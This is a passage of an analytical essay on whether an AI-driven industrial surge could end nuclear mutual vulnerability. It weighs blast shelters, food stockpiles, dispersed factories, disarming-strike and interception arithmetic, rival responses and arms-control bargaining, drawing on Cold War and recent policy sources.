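Fire and flying debris kill unsheltered people well beyond the 5-psi line, so 5 kilometres is a fair guess at the lethal radius of a one-megaton weapon over a city without shelters. A 100-psi shelter would cut that radius to about 1 kilometre and the lethal area 25-fold, from 79 km² to 3 km².

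A thousand such warheads would cover about 79,000 km² of unsheltered city, more than a quarter of all urban land in the United States. Against 100-psi shelters, they would cover about 3,100 km², or 1% of urban land. To make up the difference, the attacker would need 25,000 warheads, about twice as many as exist. Against blast, the shelters would protect people as well as interceptors that stopped 96% of the attack, and they would still work if a common-mode failure disabled every interceptor.

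Deaths would fall less than these areas suggest, because the attacker would aim at the most crowded places. At New York City's average density, about 11,000 people per km², one warhead would still kill around 35,000 people in 100-psi shelters, compared with more than 800,000 without shelters.

### Switzerland's shelters

Switzerland has come closest to sheltering everybody. VOA's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* traces the programme to a 1963 law, and swissfederalism.ch's *New brochure on population shelters* counts about nine million places, slightly more than one per resident. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* says these places are in some 370,000 shelters, mostly in the basements of houses and apartment blocks, and that some inner cities still have too few places. In a municipality without enough places, anyone building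 housing has to include a shelter. An owner who doesn't build one pays 1,400 francs per place towards public shelters.

The fee matches the average cost of a place. The Swiss defence ministry's explanatory report *Modification de l'ordonnance sur la protection civile (ouvrages de protection)* (2025) calculates this cost as the extra cost of a shelter over an ordinary cellar of the same size, for shelters with 25 to 200 places. The concrete lasts 80 to 100 years, but the ventilators and filters need replacing after about 40. Many have reached that age, and most cantons refused to cover any shortfall in renovation funds.

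The usual Swiss shelter can withstand about one bar, or 15 psi. Against a one-megaton ground burst, it would cut the lethal radius from 5 kilometres to about 2.4, reducing the lethal area only about fourfold. Such shelters would be very useful to a neutral country worried about fallout and distant explosions, but a state expecting warheads on its own cities would want stronger ones.

### What Americans planned in the 1960s

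American civil defence kept falling behind the weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report for Congress, describes how planners in the early 1950s expected to empty cities in the hours it would take Soviet bombers to arrive. Hydrogen bombs then made it useless to move people only a short distance, and missiles left no time to move them farther. After the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy proposed to find and stock existing fallout shelters, subsidise them in new buildings, and build more where they were needed, but Congress authorised only the finding and stocking.

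The survey eventually found 245 million shelter places. Most were in areas the Soviet Union was likely to bomb, and many were on the upper floors of tall buildings, which gave better protection from fallout but left people more exposed to blast. The government stocked some with food and medical supplies, which later expired.

Proper blast shelters were designed but never built. In 1967 the engineering company Bechtel designed a 25-psi system for Providence, Rhode Island, at about $750 a place in 1985 dollars. According to Chester and Zimmerman, most such studies put the cost between $500 and $1,000. A 1968 estimate put shelters of 50 to 100 psi at about $1,000 a place and identified the supply of trained workers as the main limit on construction. The economy could absorb no more than $5 billion to $7 billion of construction a year at the prices of the time, so sheltering the most crowded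 areas would have taken a decade.

Shelters cost much less when they are part of a building that is going up anyway. Chester and Zimmerman give typical prices of $1,000 for a place in a small separate blast shelter, $300 for one in a new basement, and $50 for fallout protection in a new masonry building.

### Shelters for 340 million people

The Swiss price is about $1,750 per person at recent exchange rates, so shelters for 340 million Americans would cost roughly $600 billion. The table compares this with Chester and Zimmerman's prices for separate blast shelters, tripled to allow for inflation since 1985. It assumes US output of $32 trillion a year.

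| Price per place | Total | Share of a year's output now | After two doublings | After four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,750, Swiss average | $0.6 trillion | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $3,000, typical American blast shelter | $1.0 trillion | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $7,500, expensive American blast shelter | $2.6 trillion | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |

The Swiss figure is too low for the United States, where many houses have no basement to strengthen. But even the middle figure, spread over ten years, would cost about 0.3% of output a year. The country could afford blast shelters today and chooses not to build them, so the commenter's proposal depends less on wealth than it appears to.

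An industrial explosion would mainly make shelters faster to build. A 1980 study described by Chester and Zimmerman estimated that the United States could shelter 140 million people within a year, using a quarter of its output of reinforcing bars and plate steel. Robots would end the shortage of builders, and a few doublings of steel output would remove most of the strain on materials. A rival would then have a year or less to respond, instead of ten years.

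### The argument over Soviet civil defence

The Soviet Union took shelters more seriously than the United States did, and American analysts argued in the late 1970s about whether this threatened deterrence. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) estimated that blast shelters could hold about 110,000 leaders and at least 10% to 20% of the urban population. Everyone else would have to leave the cities, which would take two or three days, or up to a week for the largest.

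The estimates of how many people this would save varied enormously, as the Office of Technology Assessment showed by setting them side by side.

| Source | Assumption | Soviet deaths or casualties |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | worst case, no preparation | well over 100 million killed or injured |
| CIA | a week to prepare | low tens of millions killed or injured |
| Boeing | official evacuation plan carried out, with hasty shelters | 2% of the population killed |
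| US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | evacuation | 25 to 35 million killed |
| US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | evacuation, with American reserve weapons aimed at the evacuees | 70 to 85 million killed |

Boeing made American missiles and the disarmament agency negotiated limits on them, so each had reasons to prefer its own answer. But most of the gap between their answers comes from assumptions that neither could test. Boeing assumed that people would scatter widely and dig shelters. The agency assumed that a third to two-thirds of them would have little protection from fallout, and that the United States would aim at them if it wanted to kill as many as possible.

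*Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, a declassified American document, estimated that 80% to 90% of an evacuated Soviet population would have survived an initial attack in 1978, compared with 35% to 65% of Americans who stayed where they were. Even at those survival rates, the Soviet Union would have lost 23 to 50 million people at once. Its leaders never behaved as though civil defence had made them safe from American retaliation.

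### Getting in and staying in

A missile fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away can arrive in ten minutes. If officials needed three minutes to detect it and sound the alarm, people would have seven minutes to reach a shelter, enough to walk about 600 metres at 5 kilometres an hour. Bechtel's shelters for Providence were up to half an hour's walk from the people who would use them. Owners of Swiss shelters have five days to clear out stored belongings and set up beds, and the Swiss defence ministry (DDPS) admits that many commuters would be far from their assigned places in the daytime.

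A state planning a disarming strike could sound the sirens as its own weapons launched, but it couldn't safely start moving people to shelter days earlier. Pimpale's plan relies on surprise, and evacuating American cities would give the rival a clear warning to disperse its submarines and mobile launchers. The shelters would therefore have to be always ready and close to where people live and work.

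People in the path of fallout would then have to stay inside. The dose rate falls to about 1% of its level an hour after the explosion in two days, and to 0.1% in two weeks. Where fallout is very heavy, the rate might start at 1,000 roentgens an hour. Someone in the open would receive about 3,000 roentgens over the first few days, and 450 is enough to kill half the people exposed. A shelter that cuts radiation 100-fold would reduce the dose to about 30. After two weeks the rate outside would be about one roentgen an hour, low enough for short trips but not for normal life.

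Two weeks in a shelter is unpleasant but possible, if the shelter stays cool. In an American trial in August 1962, 100 Navy volunteers spent two weeks in a buried steel shelter. The first week was so hot and humid that the investigators thought a second one like it would probably have been fatal. The University of Georgia later tested about 3,500 paid volunteers in shelter stays of up to two weeks, and about a tenth left early. In a July test with 30 schoolchildren, 40% left early. People in a real war would have a much better reason to stay, but some would probably still leave to look for relatives.

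Fire is more dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that a large fire can fill shelters with carbon monoxide or use up their oxygen, and that rubble can stay intolerably hot for days. Chester and Zimmerman reply that the 1943 Hamburg firestorm killed more than 40,000 people but nobody inside a purpose-built bunker. Most died in ordinary basements or in the streets. Swiss shelters have filters, blast valves and emergency exits, but the authorities plan for stays of hours or days. A state preparing for heavy fallout would need to equip every shelter with power, cooling, water and several weeks of food, which a rich automated economy could supply.

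### Food and climate after the war

People who survived the blast and fallout could still starve. If enough soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, it would block sunlight for years. Climate scientists led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a full war between the United States and Russia would cut the calories from the world's crops by about 90% within three or four years, and that more than 5 billion people could die. Modellers at Los Alamos National Laboratory concluded in 2018 that a smaller war between India and Pakistan would put too little soot high enough to have much effect. The dispute is mainly about how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody can test.

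Shelters would not reduce soot, because the buildings above them would still burn. Interceptors would help by keeping warheads away from cities. But the leader's own attack could add soot if it used nuclear weapons near towns or forests.

A state could prepare by storing food. One person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year, so five years' supply for 340 million people would be about 375 million tonnes, less than one American grain harvest. At $200 a tonne, it would cost about $75 billion, an eighth of the price of Swiss-style shelters. Storing it safely in many places would add to the cost, but a state could do all of this without an industrial explosion.

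The stockpile would feed only the people it was for, so if the pessimistic models are right, the leader's allies and trading partners would go hungry, including countries that supplied its factories. Survivors would also lack more than food. The Office of Technology Assessment found that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after a nuclear war ended, as stocks ran out faster than production recovered.

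### Aiming at the shelters

A rival that knew about the shelters would change how it used its warheads. A one-megaton weapon flattens the most ordinary buildings when it explodes high in the air, producing a blast pressure of 5 psi out to about 7 kilometres. But a burst at that height leaves little or no area above 40 or 50 psi, so people in shelters of that strength would mostly survive the blast.

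To kill people in shelters, the rival would have to explode its warheads at or near the ground. The 5-psi radius would shrink to about 4 kilometres, and the area of flattened buildings would fall by almost two-thirds. Shelters would therefore save some of the city as well as the people underneath it. Ground bursts would also produce more fallout, which would endanger people far from the target.

Entrances are the weakest part of a blast shelter. A blast wave that hits a flat door head-on can load it with several times the wave's own pressure, and in a corner the pressure can rise tenfold. Even a few inches of dust or broken masonry can jam a badly designed hatch. A rival could try to bury the exits of a deep shelter instead of breaking its roof. Robots could cheaply dig several exits, well apart and away from tall buildings, to make that harder.

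Spreading people out would be more effective than strengthening their shelters. If a state put 1,000 people in each 100-psi bunker and built the bunkers just over 2 kilometres apart, a one-megaton warhead could destroy only one, and a thousand such warheads would kill at most about a million people by blast. But the bunkers for 340 million people would be spread over some 1.4 million km², twice the area of Texas. People living in today's cities could not reach them within ten minutes. They would have to move near the bunkers, or leave days before a war, which would warn the rival.

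Full automation might make such a move practical, since people who no longer worked in factories or offices wouldn't have to live near them, though they might not agree to move.

### Public consent

In 1959, when only men could vote in Swiss national referendums, 62.3% of voters supported adding civil protection to the constitution, according to Newly Swissed. The programme has lasted six decades partly because it is little burden in peacetime. Most shelters are also used as cellars, and builders pay for them as part of the cost of a house. Even so, the property owners' association objected to the new fee and proposed a fee between 465 and 930 francs instead.

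Americans never accepted anything comparable. The Office of Technology Assessment records that they disagreed about more than money, as some thought shelters would strengthen deterrence by making American threats more believable, while others feared they would make nuclear war seem survivable and therefore more likely. Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued in the 1980s that shelters made most sense alongside missile defence, since no defence would stop every warhead. Chester and Zimmerman also thought that if a missile defence stopped more than 90% of an attack, adding shelters could save lives more cheaply than adding interceptors.

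A rival would most fear a government that suddenly built bunkers for its whole population while putting large numbers of interceptors in orbit. That government would have trouble convincing anyone that it only wanted to protect itself.

### Rebuilding from dispersed factories

Shelters protect people, but not the industry they would need afterwards. The commenter answered that an automated economy could regrow its industry. If a share *f* of its factories survived and the stock doubled every *D* months, the stock would return to its old size in *D* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

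| Share of industry surviving | Doublings needed | Recovery, 12-month doubling | Recovery, 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 10 years |

These times would be very short by historical standards. They depend on the surviving factories still including every industry in the right proportions, which an attacker would try to prevent.

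Suppose the economy needs 400 different industries, about as many as in Binder's model, and each factory has a 50% chance of surviving. With five factories per industry, the chance that every industry keeps at least one would be practically zero. With ten it would be 68%, and with 15 almost 99%. But a rival can pick its targets, so it would start with the industries that had the fewest sites. The American missile industry would be an easy early target because some of its parts come from a single supplier.

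Dispersal would have to be deliberate, because a few large plants are usually cheaper to run than many small ones. With 25 sites for each industry, the state would have 10,000 factories, and 1,000 warheads could destroy about a tenth of them if each could hit only one. A fast-growing economy could disperse more easily than an old one, because after four doublings nearly all its factories would be new and it could choose where to put them. The power lines, railways and pipelines connecting the factories would still be vulnerable. The CIA found that the Soviet Union had dispersed its industry very little, even though it could order factories to move.

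Factories can also bury or cover their machines. Boeing tested this in 1978 by packing equipment in bags of aluminium chips under a few feet of soil, and claimed that factories protected this way could soon be working again. The disarmament agency called hardening factories above ground futile. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that nothing survives a warhead aimed straight at it, but that hardened machines could force the attacker to use several warheads on a site that a single one would otherwise have destroyed.

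The commenter's stored AI systems could replace engineers who died, and keeping thousands of copies in caves would cost almost nothing. Running them would take chips and electricity, though, and the chip industry is one of the most concentrated in the world and slow to rebuild. Stockpiling spare chips underground would help, but leaving them idle would slow the state's growth before the war.

A larger economy also has more to lose. If output doubled four times and the new factories stood around the same cities, each warhead would destroy 16 times as much industry as it would today. But the leader could lose more and still be ahead. The 80,000 Hours summary of Shulman's interview mentions economies growing to 1,000 times the size of their rivals'. A state that far ahead could lose 99% of its industry and still produce ten times as much as an undamaged rival.

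For a state with a smaller lead, recovery time would matter more than the value of what it lost. If industry doubles every year, losing half of it would set a state back a year, which is longer than the seven-month lead over China in AI that Pimpale gives the United States. An American war with Russia could therefore give China the lead even if the United States rebuilt everything on schedule. Robot factories might replace themselves in a few years, but a city's population would take generations to grow back.

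## Mutual vulnerability: what would have to be true for it to end

Shelters and spare factories reduce what a state loses when warheads land, but its leaders still have to decide how much they are willing to lose. Mutual vulnerability ends only if the losses they expect from retaliation fall below that level and they trust the estimate. There is no agreed level, and the best-known proposals differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

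### How much damage still deters

In 1965 McNamara told Congress that the United States should be able to absorb a first strike and then destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry, a capability he called assured destruction. By 1968 he had lowered the requirement to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. His analysts had calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of Soviet citizens and destroy about three-quarters of industry. Another 400 would add only nine percentage points to the deaths and one to the industrial damage. His criteria marked roughly the point where extra warheads stopped adding much. They helped the Pentagon decide when to stop buying missiles, but they were not an estimate of the fewest warheads that would deter Soviet leaders.

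Others thought the answer was very few. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that any sane leader would regard a decision that cost even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. For much of the Cold War, British planners judged that being able to destroy Moscow was enough to deter the Soviet Union.

McNamara's lower criterion, a fifth of the population, would be 68 million people in the United States today. Five one-megaton warheads would kill about 4 million if each hit somewhere as crowded as New York and nobody had a shelter. That is about 6% of McNamara's criterion, but ten times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War. A defence that let five warheads through would therefore end assured destruction as McNamara defined it, but fail completely by Bundy's standard.

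In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a similar split among today's specialists. Most academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy calls the choice political and doubts anyone can define unacceptable damage in advance, since it depends on the stakes and the leaders. Pimpale expects authoritarian governments, and any government already at war, to be more willing to accept losing a city or two.

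### Five warheads out of a thousand

Suppose a rival has *N* warheads, a first strike destroys a share *f* of them, and interceptors stop a share *i* of the rest. The expected number that land is *N*(1 − *f*)(1 − *i*). If the rival has 1,000 warheads, the first strike destroys 95% of them, and interceptors stop 90% of the remaining 50, then five are expected to land. The table shows the results for other values of both percentages.

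| Destroyed before launch | 99% of the rest intercepted | 90% intercepted | 50% intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 80% | 2 | 20 | 100 |

Small changes in performance have large effects. If the first strike destroyed 90% of the arsenal instead of 95%, twice as many warheads would land. If each warhead's fate were independent of the others', the chance that none landed would be 0.7% in the basic case and 90% if both layers worked 99% of the time. Raising that chance to 99% would require both layers to work about 99.7% of the time.

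The table also makes the attacker's position look better than it would be in a real war, because it treats the two layers as independent. Suppose a defence is built, like Pimpale's, only for the warheads that survive a first strike, and can engage at most 100 and stop 90 of them. If the first strike missed three submarines with 64 warheads each, 192 warheads would survive and 102 would land, instead of the 19 that a 90% interception rate implies.

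A fault that affects both layers makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a spy or a satellite reveals the attack in time for the rival to launch half its arsenal. The defence would stop 90 of those 500 warheads, and 410 would land. The expected number landing rises from five to about 13. Raising both layers to 99% would reduce it only to about eight, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from the 2% chance that the rival launches in time.

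Mass production would help most here. If the leader had enough interceptors to engage all 500 warheads and stop 90% of them, 50 would land in the bad case, and the average across all cases would fall to about six. At the 55% success rate of current American interceptors, that would take three interceptors per warhead, or 1,500 in total. If ten convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, it would take 16,500. A large interceptor stock would limit the damage from a failed first strike, as long as the interceptors didn't fail for the same reason the strike did.

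If everyone reached a 100-psi shelter in time, five warheads would kill about 175,000 people instead of 4 million.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A defense that lets through an average of five warheads per attack might let through about five every time, or none in 99 attacks out of 100 and 500 in the other. A cautious leader might prefer the first and a gambler the second, but either would need to know which system they had.

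James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, doubts that an attacker could know a disarming strike would work. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that such a strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and that the whole sequence can't be tested in the real world. If an attack required 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37% of the time.

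Mass production partly solves this, since a rich attacker can duplicate almost everything. With an independent backup for every step, the chance of complete success rises to 99.9%. Cheap interceptors would also allow far more testing. To be 95% confident that something fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 successes in a row. The current American long-range interceptor has been tested 20 times. A state that made tens of thousands of interceptors could test-fire 300 in a few months.

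But in tests, those interceptors would be hitting the attacker's imitation of the rival's warheads. The rival's decoys, secret procedures and commanders' behaviour would stay untested until the attack. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe a report that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and whether he would act on it if he did.

Evidence from the Cold War suggests that leaders worry about the few weapons a first strike might miss. McNamara's notes of a White House meeting on 21 October 1962 record that the general who would have led an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba did not expect to destroy them all, even in good conditions. Kennedy chose a blockade instead. Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983 that found the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The Navy was also tracking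 Soviet submarines well at the time. No president tried to use this advantage, but none was looking for a war either.

The same crisis shows that leaders sometimes run enormous risks. Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the odds of war between one in three and even. A government that thought it was about to become helpless might accept odds that would look insane in peacetime.

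An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that an advantage in finding or hiding weapons may not last long, and that neither side may be able to tell in real time who has it. The essay predicts that this uncertainty will encourage arms racing but also make a first strike less tempting.

### A large arsenal and a small one

Against North Korea's 60 or so warheads, the same system, which destroys 95% of warheads before launch and intercepts 90% of the rest, would let through 0.3 warheads on average and stop everything 74% of the time. Against the 1,000 warheads China is expected to have by 2030, it would stop everything less than 1% of the time. An industrial lead far too small to defeat a great power's arsenal could therefore be enough against a small nuclear state.

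China is also harder to beat because its own AI industry and factories let it respond in kind. Most of its warheads are in storage, which is a weakness, but the attacker would need years to build its defences, and China could use that time to load the warheads onto missiles. To exploit the weakness, the attacker would have to build the largest missile defence in history without alarming China.

If China attacked the United States, it would face the American arsenal and possibly those of Britain and France. The NATO treaty commits both countries to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves. Pimpale thinks it is extremely unclear whether they would honour that commitment with nuclear weapons, but China could hardly assume they wouldn't.

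Even small arsenals have deterred much richer states. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give way on issues it cares about. One reason is that Seoul is close enough for the North to bombard with conventional weapons. Neither a strike on the North's 60 warheads nor a missile shield over America would prevent that. Interception rates also wouldn't count a few warheads smuggled in by sea.

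### What a rival would see

Pimpale allows two to five years for preparing a disarming strike, a period he calls the breakout time. Missile defence is the slowest part, and interceptors designed to hit rising missiles are hard to disguise.

The launches alone would be easy to notice. Pimpale's 100,000 orbiting interceptors would weigh about 100,000 tonnes. If each rocket lifted 100 tonnes, the load SpaceX is aiming for with Starship, the leader would have to launch almost every day for three years. Winter-Levy expects visible construction like this to give rivals more time to respond than better software for analysing intelligence, which they might never notice.

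That is true only if construction is slow. When output keeps doubling, most of the weapons appear near the end. If the leader's stock doubled every year on the way to 100,000 interceptors, it would reach 12,500 three years before the finish and 50,000 one year before. If it doubled every three months, it would be about 6,000 a year before the finish. A rival that waited until it saw 10,000 interceptors would have more than three years left in the first case but ten months in the second. To have more time, the rival would have to react to the factories before they had built that many interceptors, and those factories might be civilian.

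### The rival's choices while the defences go up

The rival could respond before the system worked. Pimpale expects states that merely fear losing their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Raising alert levels is the quickest response. Dispersing mobile launchers and bombers and sending more submarines to sea would turn known targets into hidden ones within days. Launch on warning also protects missiles in silos, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

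Goldstein and Salib suggest that a threatened government could go further by letting more people order a launch, or by building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. It could also threaten to disrupt the world's climate by exploding a hidden stockpile at home. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for launching after an attack has killed the leadership. The Modern War Institute essay quotes a North Korean statement from 2022 that a strike on its command system would trigger a nuclear launch "automatically and immediately". All these measures make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely.

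In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will try to sabotage any AI project that could let a rival dominate them, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think this threat, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, could keep the peace as the threat of nuclear retaliation has. Pimpale thinks such attacks would work only early on. Combining several kinds of cyberattack might delay the leader by several months, but once the leader has trained its AI systems, they are cheap to run, and destroying data centres would come too late.

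A lead in mass production stays vulnerable to sabotage for longer than a lead in software, because it depends on physical facilities. A state in the middle of a production surge still needs rocket motor plants, ammonium perchlorate and launch pads, and today some of these exist at only one or two sites. Rapid industrial growth would end this vulnerability only once the leader had built enough duplicates.

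The most extreme choice is to attack before the defences are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. Those cases suggest that governments usually accept a rival's growing strength, but in both the rival was gaining its own deterrent, whereas here it would be taking away theirs. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. That belief could prompt an attack even if the defences would never have worked.

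### Bargaining before the window closes

A treaty would be safer than any of these responses, and Pimpale considers it the best option for the weaker side. He draws on a 1995 paper by Fearon, which argues that because war hurts both sides, some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. Settlements fail when states hide information or can't commit to keeping their promises. A state whose lead grows every year has the second problem, because it could sign a treaty today and break it once it was stronger.

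Pimpale proposes that the leader hand over something it would forfeit by cheating, such as designs for its previous generation of missiles or the trained parameters of its AI models. AI inspectors could examine secret sites and then have their memories erased. He warns that the terms would still be painful, because the leader would base its demands on the strength it expected to have later. It might ask for minerals, open markets or claims in space that seemed out of proportion to its present lead.

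A limit on orbiting interceptors would be much easier to check than a limit on AI, because inspectors can count interceptors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the 2025 collection, argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are often identical. Fast-growing factories would weaken a limit on interceptors, though. Going from 100 interceptors to 100,000 would take ten years if the stock doubled yearly, but only two and a half if it doubled every three months. At the faster rate, a treaty would also have to limit the factories, which make many other things.

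### Would a faster surge be safer?

A faster build shortens the dangerous period but leaves the rival with worse options. Pimpale expects new submarines to take at least five years, so the rival could finish them only if the leader's build were slow. Against a two-year build, the rival would have only quick measures such as launch on warning, sabotage and attack.

The total risk of war during a buildup depends on how long the buildup lasts and how dangerous each year is. To illustrate with invented numbers, a ten-year buildup with a 2% yearly chance of war would carry an 18% chance of war overall. A three-year buildup would carry a 14% chance if the yearly chance were 5%, and a 27% chance if it were 10%. A faster buildup is therefore safer only if it doesn't frighten the rival too much.

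Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger in the AI race is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes people cut corners. Kreps's argument seems weaker for interceptors than for AI, because a rival with full information would know exactly when its deterrent would fail.

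The leader would have to replace about a fifth of its interceptors every year, so the danger would continue after the full set was in orbit. If its factories or launch sites stopped working, its rival's deterrent would begin to recover.

### The case that vulnerability lasts

Fearon argues that AI could end mutual vulnerability only through a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He expects neither, mainly because the rival would have many alternatives. It could multiply decoys, choose attack routes at random, hide weapons on the seabed, or smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities. He passes on a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal if the oceans became transparent. By the earlier sweep calculation, about 73 drones could search the lake in a day, but somebody would have to get them into central Siberia and keep them there, and building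 a thousand times as many wouldn't solve that problem.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on how each side adapts to the other, a process in which the defender's cheap countermeasures need to defeat only one part of the attacker's plan. They allow for "windows of vulnerability", when one side improves faster than the other can adapt, and they think a very fast AI advance could open one.

The best reply in favour of mass production is that the leading state needs only enough layers of defence to reduce the expected damage to a level it will accept, plus enough spare capacity to survive if its estimate is wrong. Mass production can supply backups, realistic tests, several interceptor designs, and shelters. Alternative delivery methods also have limits. A smuggled bomb deters only if the leading state knows or suspects it is there, and that suspicion would justify searching every container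 and cargo hold, which cheap robots could do. Finding a bomb might start the war it was supposed to prevent.

This reply has some force if the rival has only a few dozen warheads or is slow to react. It is much weaker for China or Russia, because each could start loading warheads, hiding launchers and raising its alert level years before the last layer was finished. Mutual vulnerability with either country would end only if both layers worked about 99% of the time against forces that had prepared for them, the layers had no fault in common, and the rival neither attacked nor sabotaged the build.

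A partial defence could still matter in a nuclear crisis, which Fearon compares to an auction in which states bid by accepting risk. A state that expected to lose five cities could accept more risk than one that expected to lose hundreds, so it might push harder over a disputed island or a minor ally. A rival defending its own territory or its government's survival would probably still accept more risk than that state would.
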